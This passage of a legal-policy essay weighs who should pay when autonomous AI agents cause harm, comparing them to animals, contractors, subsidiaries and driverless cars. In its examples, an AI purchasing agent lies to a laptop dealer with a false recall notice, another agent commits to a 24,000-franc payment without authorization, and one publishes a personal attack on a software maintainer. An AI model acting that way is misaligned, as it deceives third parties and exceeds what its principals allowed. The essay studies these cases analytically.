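AI companies could ask for the same treatment, since nearly all their agents do commercial work. But the exception has nothing to do with independence, because a sheepdog has as much a will of its own as a pet does. It also seems to favor the wrong keepers, because a business can include the cost of accidents in its prices and a family with a pet can't. The farmers' best argument was that one bad accident could ruin a smallholder. That might justify some relief for a three-person start-up, but hardly for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the farmers did not get an ordinary negligence rule, because the burden of proof is on the keeper, not the victim.

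### Testing whether liability prevents dog bites

Halligan based her argument about owners' incentives on general principles of tort law, not on counts of bites. To isolate the effect of strict liability, a researcher could compare American states, but could not rely on insurance claims to count bites. Strict liability makes claims easier to win, so claims may rise even while bites fall. Similarly, a rise in successful lawsuits over AI agents after a change in the law would not show that the agents had become more dangerous.

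### Unpredictable animals and foreseeable risks

In modern law, a keeper who cannot predict what an animal will do generally bears more liability for that reason. The keeper of a tiger is liable because nobody can rely on a tiger to behave safely. The Henleys had to pay for a panic they could not have foreseen that night.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Buckle v Holmes* (1926), an English court held that a cat's owner did not have to pay for a neighbor's pigeons that the cat had killed, because cats kill birds by nature. Cats are at least as independent as dogs and harder to train, but their owners owe less, largely because cats do little damage and many people keep them. The scienter rule also makes it easier to hold an owner liable for a dog that has already bitten three people than for one that has never bitten anyone, even though the first dog is more predictable.

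The relevant factor is a known risk of serious harm whose timing is unpredictable. An autonomous AI system may or may not pose such a risk. An agent that sorts photographs without supervision, like a cat, poses little risk of serious harm. The developer of an agent that can move money or write to strangers will have trouble using unpredictability as an excuse, since keepers of dangerous animals have long made that argument and lost.

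### Proposals to treat robots like animals

Several scholars have suggested applying these rules to machines. In a 2009 paper, Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. Kelley and colleagues (2010) also distinguished between safe and dangerous robots, and suggested that governments might restrict or ban the dangerous ones, as some do with dangerous dogs.

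Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, went further and proposed strict liability for the owners of driverless cars. Their abstract, which Public Citizen's *Liability for self-driving car crashes* reprints, points out that dogs and computers are both property that can act independently. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* favors horse accidents as the model. Keating (2024), in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, compares driverless cars to straying animals and argues that responsibility can pass through a machine that lacks moral agency but "cannot end with" it.

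Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object that the comparison is misleading. The philosopher John Danaher, in his blog post *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), quotes their argument that people create robots entirely but only train animals. They would still hold manufacturers liable, because robots are products with some unpredictability, so their conclusion is much the same as the one drawn from animals. Danaher doubts that robot makers understand their machines as completely as this argument suggests. The doubt is stronger for AI models, because developers cannot interpret most of what their models learn in training. Danaher also thinks the comparison is useful against anyone who believes that a machine's autonomy excuses its maker, because owners of autonomous animals are already liable.

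Danaher discusses how much control we require animal keepers to have. The neuroscientist José Delgado once put electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped its charge with a radio transmitter. We could require every dog owner to carry a similar device, but we don't, probably because we think it would be cruel. If AI agents have no interests of their own, that objection doesn't apply, and courts can expect a developer to install monitoring and an off switch. If some agents do have interests, courts might have to accept less control over them. That would leave more risk for someone to bear, and it would be odd to place it on the laptop dealer.

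The comparison with animals is weaker for AI agents that can plan and write. An animal's keeper can guard against a short list of harms with a fence and a muzzle. An agent might forge a document, work out that its keeper is away or persuade someone to help it, so it may do harm in ways its keeper has never thought of. But a developer can give an agent detailed instructions and test whether it follows them, which an animal's keeper cannot do.

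The number of copies in use matters particularly for the scienter rule, which depends on what a keeper knew about an animal's dangerous tendency. When a spaniel bites, its owner learns something about that dog but almost nothing about the neighbor's. If one copy of a purchasing agent lies, however, every company using the same version has reason to suspect its own copy. If the developer announces the fault, thousands of deployers may know of the dangerous tendency by the next morning. The developer might then release an update and argue that the new version has no bad record, as an owner might after replacing a biting dog with a puppy. A court could sensibly ask for evidence that the update had removed the fault.

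The hardest problem is deciding who the keeper is. A breeder who sells a healthy puppy rarely owes anything when it bites someone years later, because the duty has passed to the new owner. If courts treated the hotel group as the keeper and the developer as the breeder, the dealer could recover the $50,000 from the hotel group, and the developer might pay nothing. This version of the comparison could benefit developers greatly, but it would hurt victims whenever the deployer couldn't pay a judgment.

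But a developer chooses an agent's character in much more detail than a breeder chooses a dog's. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers also does something close to keeping a sold dog in its own kennels, changing the dog's training overnight and charging the buyer for each hour of its work. Breeders don't normally do this, so such a developer looks like a second keeper as well as a breeder. A developer that sells a copy outright and gives up all access looks much more like a breeder alone, and the victim would need a product liability or negligence claim to hold it liable.

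## Contractors and subsidiaries: what happens when giving up control lowers liability

Companies can lower their liability by giving up control, either by hiring an independent contractor instead of an employee or by moving a risky business into a subsidiary. They owe less because someone else decides how to do the work, and the autonomy defense would do something similar for AI developers. A 1998 U.S. Supreme Court ruling made giving up control more attractive in some states than in others, so economists could measure how companies responded.

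### The employee rule and the contractor rule

Under the rule of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose them carefully and had forbidden the act. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. According to *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of the textbook *Commonwealth Caribbean Tort Law*, the traditional test for telling employees from contractors is whether the hirer controls how the work is done as well as what the work is.

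Suppose a bakery's own driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The bakery pays. If the bakery had hired a courier company that picks its own drivers, vans and routes, the cyclist would have to sue the courier company.

The test is whether the employer has the right to control the work, even if it never uses that right. American courts have treated ship captains and skilled craftsmen as employees even when the employer had neither the knowledge nor the wish to interfere with their methods. Courts also look at other facts, such as who owns the tools and whether the worker runs a separate business. A captain at sea is about as autonomous as a worker can be, but the shipowner still pays when the captain carelessly hits a pier. So autonomy alone doesn't turn an employee into a contractor. Releasing the bakery from liability is easier to justify because the courier company has its own income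 and insurance, and can include the cost of accidents in its prices.

The contractor rule has large exceptions. A company that hires a contractor for inherently dangerous work, such as blasting or demolition, is liable if the contractor is careless about the special danger. Some duties are non-delegable, so a person who hires someone else to do the work remains liable if it goes wrong. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed three months after a mechanic had carelessly overhauled them. The driver had done nothing wrong, but the California Supreme Court held her liable for the crash because a car's owner cannot delegate the duty to keep its brakes in order.

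H2O's *Roessler v. Novak*, a chapter of an open-access casebook, notes that employers may use contractors partly to reduce their exposure to lawsuits, and asks how courts should respond. In the case, a Florida appeals court let a patient sue a hospital over a radiologist's reading of his scans. The radiologist was a contractor, but a jury could find that the hospital had presented him to patients as its own doctor.

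### Why a company might choose not to supervise

Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that the contractor rule gives organizations bad incentives. An organization is liable for its employees' wrongs but not its contractors', so it has a reason to avoid direct control over workers, even where control would be an efficient way to prevent accidents. It also has too little reason to make contractors careful by other means, and it can gain by hiring contractors who lack the assets to pay damages.

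Suppose a retailer's delivery contractor causes $100,000 of accidents a year. The retailer could cut that to $60,000 by spending $10,000 on supervision, but a court would then treat the drivers as its employees and make it pay the remaining $60,000. If the contractor can pay damages, it will charge the retailer about $100,000 a year to cover them, so the retailer will choose to supervise the drivers for a total of $70,000. If the contractor has no assets, it will charge nothing for the risk. Supervision would then cost the retailer $70,000 and save it nothing, so the retailer won't supervise, and accident victims will go on losing $100,000 a year. This happens because liability depends on control and the contractor cannot pay.

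Franchisors also choose how much control to keep. Domino's told its California franchisees in detail how to make and deliver pizza, but left them to hire, supervise and discipline their own staff. A teenage employee of one franchise said that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Domino's was not vicariously liable, because it did not control how the franchise managed its staff. The decision gives franchisors a reason to stay out of how local managers treat their employees. It doesn't prove that franchisors became less careful, since they also have ordinary commercial reasons to leave staffing to local owners.

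Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that respondeat superior remains important in an economy where banks use independent call centers and oil companies use drilling contractors, and that the common belief that companies can escape liability under many laws by outsourcing work or creating subsidiaries is incomplete. If so, companies have less incentive to avoid control than a simple statement of the contractor rule suggests. The best data on whether this incentive changes behavior concern pollution.

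### United States v. Bestfoods

A 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of toxic sites pay to clean them up. The average cleanup costs $43 million. If a subsidiary that ran a polluting plant cannot pay or no longer exists, the government tries to collect from the parent company.

Shareholders, including parent companies, normally have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when Superfund overrode this protection by making a parent an "operator". Three regional circuits held a parent liable if it could control the subsidiary, while four required actual control. The other four required the government to "pierce the corporate veil", usually by showing that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

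In June 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court replaced all these approaches with one rule in *U.S. v. Bestfoods*. A parent is liable as an operator only if it takes part in running the polluting facility itself. It may appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve budgets and monitor performance without becoming liable. The government must show involvement that is "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". Veil piercing remains a separate route to liability. In the seven circuits that had used broader tests, parents could now keep the power to control a subsidiary and face less liability for what it did.

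The facts of the case illustrate Arlen and MacLeod's worry. CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a chemical company with a heavily polluted plant in Michigan. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because CPC's environmental affairs director had played "a conspicuous part in dealing with the toxic risks" there. *US v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) reports that his conduct included asking the subsidiary to keep him informed about pollution control problems and to copy him on correspondence. The trial court eventually decided that he had stayed within normal oversight, so CPC was not liable as an operator. But a cautious parent company could still conclude that it is safest if its environmental director never asks about a subsidiary's plant. Courts do need to examine such involvement, because a parent's employee can also make pollution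 worse. But this leaves a parent that ignores the problem at less risk of liability than one that tries to help and does it badly.

### Did polluters become less careful?

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. They compared how emissions changed between 1994 and 2003 at plants in the seven circuits with broader tests (the treatment group), whose parent companies gained protection, and at plants in the other four circuits (the control group), whose parents already had it. The data came from plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on each toxic chemical they released, and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The most demanding versions of the analysis compared plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemical, so that a company's general decline or a change in demand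 for one solvent would not distort the result.

In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground, the main target of Superfund, rose by 5–9% at the plants it affected, relative to other plants. The increase was about 17% at plants with publicly traded parent companies.

Akey and Appel found that the plants polluted more because they had cut back on pollution control. Output and employment did not clearly change, so higher production does not explain the increase. Changes to the production process that reduce waste, such as better equipment or piping, became 16–35% less common, depending on the version of the analysis. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. Subsidiaries with poor credit accounted for the results. This is consistent with parents responding to the ruling, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

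Several checks support this interpretation. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase. The two groups followed similar trends before 1998. The result held after removing any one circuit and when comparing only neighboring states on opposite sides of the old legal divide. Air and water pollution, which Superfund cleanups rarely involve, did not clearly rise. Investors also seem to have valued the protection. Shares in the parents with the most to gain rose about 1% more than others after the oral argument, although they showed no such gain after the decision.

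### A challenge to the pollution estimate

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reanalysed the same data and found no detectable rise in pollution. The disagreement is about the use of logarithms. Nearly 85% of the observations in the pollution study were zeros, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel had added one pound to every figure before taking logs. This gives changes in small amounts a lot of weight. A plant's logged figure rises by 2.4 when its pollution goes from 0 to 10 pounds, but by only 0.7 when it goes from 100,000 to 200,000 pounds. The weighting also depends on the unit. If the plants had reported in tons, and one ton had been added to every figure, the first change would add 0.005 and the second would still add about 0.7. The 5–9% is also a share of the average logged figure, so it does not mean that the pounds released into the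 ground rose by 5–9%.

Cohn and colleagues prefer a Poisson model, which estimates proportional changes and can handle zeros without adding anything to them. Their estimate of the ruling's effect was 0.047 (standard error 0.014) with the original method and −0.050 (standard error 0.138) with the Poisson model. The Poisson estimate is compatible with anything from a 27% fall in pollution to a 25% rise, so it removes the apparent precision of the first result but doesn't show that pollution stayed the same.

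The criticism is part of a wider one. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers that used such transformations. Between 14% and 37% of the estimates behind the papers' main claims gained or lost statistical significance after modest changes to the method.

Akey and Appel had tried adding 1,000 pounds instead of one, without much effect on their results. More importantly, Cohn and colleagues reran only the simplest of the emissions analyses, and several other findings do not depend on adding a pound at all:

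| Outcome | Change at treated plants | Depends on adding a pound before taking logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds released into the ground | Up 5–9% on the logged scale | Yes; the Poisson model finds no clear change |
| Whether a plant released any of a chemical into the ground | Up about 0.8 percentage points, though not clearly in every version; up about 3 points with publicly traded parents | No |
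| Share of a plant's emissions that went into the ground | Up | No |
| Waste-reducing changes to the production process | Down 16–35% | No |

Companies probably took less care after the ruling, but it is much less certain how much more toxic pollution resulted. Treated plants were doing more pollution control than the others before 1998, perhaps because the stricter liability had made them. Some of the later fall in their pollution control could therefore be due to the two groups converging for unrelated reasons.

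### Small companies in hazardous industries

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied how large manufacturers can reduce their liability by handing dangerous steps to small companies. Some workplace exposures cause disease only decades later, and the damages can be enormous. By then, the small company may have few assets or may have closed. Liability rules became stricter in the early 1970s, and the paper found that small corporations then multiplied in risky industries. It estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

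That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause. The federal government introduced new rules on workplace safety and pollution in the same years, and these may also have favored small companies in hazardous industries. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, had better variation in the law to study, because states adopted their own versions of Superfund at different times and only some made polluters strictly liable. They found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

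Alberini and Austin also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases, after they accounted for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. Ringleb and Wiggins's findings suggest that liability can drive dangerous work into companies that cannot pay. This happens because a company can escape liability by handing off the work. A critic could cite this as evidence that developer liability backfires, but the original company would gain much less from the move if it also had to pay for the contractor's harm, or if the contractor had to carry insurance.

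### How an AI agent differs from a subsidiary

A contractor or subsidiary can own property, buy insurance and appear in court, so a victim who cannot collect from the hirer or parent company usually still has someone to sue. An AI agent has no assets or legal personhood, so a victim who cannot collect from its developer cannot sue the agent instead. *Operational Agency* notes that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against granting AI legal personhood.

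This difference suggests that an autonomy defense could affect behavior more than *Bestfoods* did. The ruling changed a parent's costs only when the subsidiary ran out of money, and subsidiaries with good credit showed no clear increase in pollution. An AI agent, like an insolvent subsidiary, can never pay. If a court excused the developer because the purchasing agent chose to lie, and the hotel group because it had not chosen the lie either, the dealer would lose the whole $50,000.

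The pollution evidence supports predicting that some companies will take less care when they owe less for harm they could have reduced, but other differences between the cases make it unreliable for estimating how much less testing a developer would do. A cleanup bill may arrive decades after the pollution, when the managers responsible have retired, whereas a cheated dealer complains within days. Developers also want repeat customers, and would lose some if they became known for fraud.

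A developer can exploit limited liability whether or not its product is autonomous. It could put its purchasing agent or a simple price calculator in a subsidiary with $20,000 in the bank. Minimum insurance requirements would address the problem in both cases.

### A proposal to treat some AI agents as contractors

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies the contractor rule to AI. It sorts each harmful step by how the user's plan relates to the agent's. If a person controls an AI system step by step, the system is a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. If the person follows the system's advice, as lawyers do when they file a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, the rules on professional negligence and misleading statements apply. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, so the user is not automatically liable.

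A human contractor would then have to pay for their own wrongs. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao would generally place liability on the developer or deployer that gave it dangerous abilities without suitable limits. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized the goal but not the payment, so in Yao's view the companies behind the agent may be liable for not capping its spending or requiring it to ask for approval.

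The last category is "autonomous drift", in which an agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own. Yao compares it to a "frolic", the traditional name for an employee's substantial departure from the job for private purposes. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is still at work, but one who drives 200 miles to a friend's party is on a frolic, and the employer is not liable for a crash on the way. When an AI agent drifts, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because the developer built a system that could drift without checking with the user. A developer could therefore face more liability when its system acts more independently, the reverse of the autonomy defense.

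In the laptop case, the agent used the false recall notice to get the low price the hotel group wanted, so it counts as a contractor rather than an agent that had drifted. A court using Yao's approach would ask whether the agent had to get approval before taking a step that could harm an outsider or have legal consequences. The developer would probably pay if it had sold the agent without such a check, but the hotel group could bear part of the loss if it had knowingly switched off the developer's check. Yao also proposes that developers keep tamper-resistant logs of what the agent did, and that courts be allowed to treat missing records as evidence against whoever controlled them. That would make the dealer's case easier to prove.

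The contractor category can reward users for giving up control, which is the weakness Arlen and MacLeod identified. A hotel group that reads and approves every message controls the means and may be liable for them, while one that sets a vague goal and provides no supervision can say that the agent chose its own methods. Yao limits this problem by counting it against users when they knowingly grant broad authority. In another of Yao's examples, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Its operator had let it blog without review, and Yao would make the operator's liability depend partly on how much freedom the operator had knowingly given it. Courts would need to apply this principle firmly, or users would learn to keep their instructions as vague as possible.

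Yao's rule may also release users from liability more readily than the law on human contractors does. The contractor rule developed mainly around physical accidents. Someone who authorizes a person to negotiate for them is often liable for that person's lies to the other side, even if the negotiator is an independent broker. If the hotel group had hired a human broker who sent the dealer a false recall notice, the dealer would have a good claim against the hotel group. The dealer arguably shouldn't be worse off because the hotel group used software instead.

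Yao acknowledges that the framework identifies which company should pay but doesn't ensure that it can, and suggests mandatory insurance or compensation funds for cases where it can't. A two-person start-up that built the purchasing agent might owe the dealer the full $50,000 but have only $3,000. The dealer would then also need a claim against the hotel group, and the contractor analogy makes that claim harder to win.

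## Driverless vehicles

Lawmakers have worked on liability for autonomous cars longer than for any other autonomous machine. They started with an advantage because most countries already required motor insurance, so a crash victim could usually collect even if the driver had no money. Once software began to drive, legislators had to decide whose insurance should pay and whether the person behind the wheel still counted as the driver.

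### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 system controls both, but the human must watch the road throughout. A level 3 system drives by itself in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The human may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. A level 4 system needs no human help within its approved area and can bring the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

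The biggest legal change comes between SAE levels 2 and 3, where the human is allowed to stop watching the road. British statutes don't use these levels, so the match below is approximate.

| Level | Great Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Driver, if careless | Keeper, regardless of fault; driver too, if at fault | Driver, if careless; maker, if the system is defective |
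| 3 | Insurer pays the victim, then can claim from the maker | Same as above, with a higher cap for the keeper | Driver or maker, depending on fault; few cases so far |
| 4–5 | Insurer pays the victim, then can claim from the maker or operator | Keeper, regardless of fault, with the higher cap | Usually the company running the car, under negligence or product liability |

### Britain: the insurer pays first

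Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to anyone who suffers injury or damage. A vehicle is "driving itself" if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in charge of the car can claim too, unless the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate to do so.

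Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light in Leeds and injures a cyclist, who loses £80,000. The insurer owes her the full amount, or £60,000 if a court decides that she was a quarter to blame for riding without lights. To divide the blame, the court needs someone else's fault to weigh against hers, so the Act requires it to treat the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. An autonomy defence would instead use that behaviour to reduce what the defendant owes.

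The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the company that wrote the software. But the Act did not change the law on when a manufacturer is liable, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out. If the insurer can't prove negligence or a defect, it has to recover the loss through premiums. This arrangement helps the cyclist, who can leave the difficult lawsuit to a company with lawyers and data on thousands of crashes. It puts less pressure on the developer, though insurers can charge more for models that crash often.

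The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with regulation and criminal responsibility. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in at least some circumstances. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, which should exclude start-ups that couldn't pay damages. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold safety information.

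Some authorised vehicles will still need a person who can take over. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge" and gives them immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds past a school while the user is reading a newspaper, the user commits no offence. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or cases where the user deliberately tampered with the equipment so that the car would drive itself where it shouldn't. It also ends if the car asks the user to take over and they fail to do so in time. Even then, the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and the user remains immune for any offence that results from its failure to do so. The immunity does not cover claims for damages.

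Authorisation allows legal responsibilities to shift to the self-driving entity while the vehicle drives itself, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). So in Britain a company will take on more responsibility when its product no longer needs a human to watch it.

Much of this scheme had not taken effect by late 2026. The 2018 Act's insurance rules have been in force since April 2021. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses started on 15 May 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government expects the rest of the 2024 Act, including authorisation, to be working in the second half of 2027.

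### Germany: the keeper pays, whoever drives

Germany had less to change because Section 7 of its Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for harm that arises from operating it, and that liability has never depended on who was driving. Krizic explains that a person who has a vehicle at their disposal is its keeper only if they also keep it on their own account for more than a brief period. A driver at fault is also liable. The law firm Ashurst notes that the rules on automated driving left both kinds of liability in place.

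A vehicle's keeper can escape strict liability if the cause was force majeure. *StVG-Schema* (Bezzenberger, 2007) limits this to events wholly foreign to the vehicle's operation. A landslide might qualify, but a software error almost certainly would not, because the software is part of how the car operates.

According to Gleiss Lutz, German legislators kept the keeper's liability when they allowed highly automated driving in 2017, and doubled the maximum amounts. For deaths and injuries, the cap rose from €5 million to €10 million per accident if the automated system was driving, so a keeper can owe more than if a person had been driving. A 2021 law allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas, with a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle from outside. The keeper must buy additional liability insurance for that supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

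Driverless vehicles, like animals, raise the question of whether the keeper is the right person to pay. A robotaxi company that writes its own software and owns its fleet is both keeper and developer. But a family that buys a level 3 car has no control over the software, and its insurer can recover from the manufacturer only by proving a separate claim, usually for a product defect. The hotel group in the laptop case would face the same difficulty if it paid the dealer as the agent's keeper and then tried to recover from the developer.

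### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The couple had been standing next to the Tahoe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025).

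Tesla said McGee was solely to blame. In a statement quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*, the company argued that he was speeding and reaching for his phone, and that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla found partially responsible for fatal crash involving Autopilot* (2025), the victims' side argued that the software should have warned McGee and applied the brakes.

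The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that on August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled with the victims separately. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so the victims could not collect the remaining $86 million of their losses from Tesla.

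The two sides then disagreed about how to apply a pre-trial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* explains that Tesla counted only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs counted all $129 million, so by their calculation the cap had no effect.

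Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (凤凰网, 2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's 3:1 limit on punitive damages. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems had died in committee in March.

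Partial autonomy makes shared fault likely because it divides the driving between two parties who can each fail. Autopilot steered well enough for McGee to think he could look away, but could not be relied on to stop at the junction. McGee had a duty to watch the road and didn't. Tesla designed a system that depended on the driver paying attention, and could foresee that some drivers would stop. McGee and Tesla would not have shared the blame if he had been driving an ordinary car, or if nobody had been in the driver's seat.

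The jury put part of the blame on Tesla even though its product left the driver formally in charge. One jury's percentages don't set a rule for other cases, and an appeals court may see this case differently. The punitive damages also suggest that jurors thought worse of Tesla than its 33% share of the blame implies.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver fled. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million.

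Cruise might have argued that the other driver caused the first impact, but it could hardly blame that driver for dragging the pedestrian. No one at Cruise chose that maneuver, yet the company still paid a settlement. A private settlement sets no precedent, and Cruise had other reasons to settle, having left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

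A crash involving Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, raises the separate question of how to judge careful software that still hurts someone. In January 2026 one of Waymo's cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If a court asked only whether the car drove as well as a careful person, Waymo might owe nothing. The child's lawyers could reply that a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school. Neither argument would matter much under strict liability.

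Driverless cars may also cause fewer injuries overall. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles than in a human baseline. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questions whether results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. If they do, a safer company will pay less under any of these rules, so it doesn't need an autonomy defense to benefit from being safe.

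Traffic law has been slower to adapt. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer instead.

### Shavell's case against ordinary strict liability

Many scholars want manufacturers to pay for driverless crashes regardless of fault. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* compares this change to the introduction of workers' compensation, which replaced most lawsuits by injured employees. Shavell (2020) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident risks under strict manufacturer liability would be about the same as under no liability.

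The argument uses a simple model in which every accident involves two driverless cars. Anna and Ben each lose $25,000 in a crash, so the crash costs society $50,000. The table shows the cost Anna bears under each rule.

| Rule | Own loss | Cost of paying for Ben's loss | Compensation received | Anna's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Owners strictly liable to each other | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
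| Manufacturers strictly liable to the other car's owner | $25,000 | $25,000, through a mileage fee | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

In the third row, Anna's manufacturer pays Ben and recovers the expected cost by charging her per mile. Ben's manufacturer compensates her for her own loss, so she again bears half of the true cost.

This affects which car Anna buys. In an example from Shavell's 2019 working paper, a safety feature costs $1,000 and prevents an average of 0.025 accidents a year. It saves society 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250, so it is worth having. But it saves Anna only 0.025 × $25,000 = $625, so she won't pay for it, and manufacturers have little reason to offer it. She will also travel too much. If another 1,000 miles would cause 0.015 accidents, the social cost is $750, but she counts only $375.

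Shavell proposes making owners or manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to victims. Anna would then bear $50,000 per crash and buy the feature. Victims would rely on their own insurance. Both sides would want to hide crashes from the state, but Shavell expects driverless cars to record them automatically.

In Shavell's model, a negligence rule does better than ordinary strict liability because manufacturers would make their cars as safe as the standard required. But people would still travel too much, and he doubts that courts could set good standards for matters such as whether sensors should detect black ice.

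The result depends heavily on everyone in the crash being a customer whose wish for a safe car already influences the manufacturer. A pedestrian has no such influence. Shavell accepts that when one side causes the harm and the other suffers most of it, ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well if victims must also take care. The laptop dealer, who was never the developer's customer, is in the pedestrian's position. Shavell's argument would apply better to two companies whose agents negotiate with each other and are equally likely to cheat. Even there, the remedy would make each side bear more of the cost, whereas an autonomy defense would make developers bear less.

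### The incentive to call a system less autonomous

As cars need less human attention, liability tends to shift from the person inside toward the company that made or keeps the car. The main exception is driver-assistance systems. Their makers tell customers to stay alert and ready to take over, so much of the blame for a crash stays with the human even when software was doing most of the driving.

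The person supervising a driverless vehicle can end up with nearly all of the blame for a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over.

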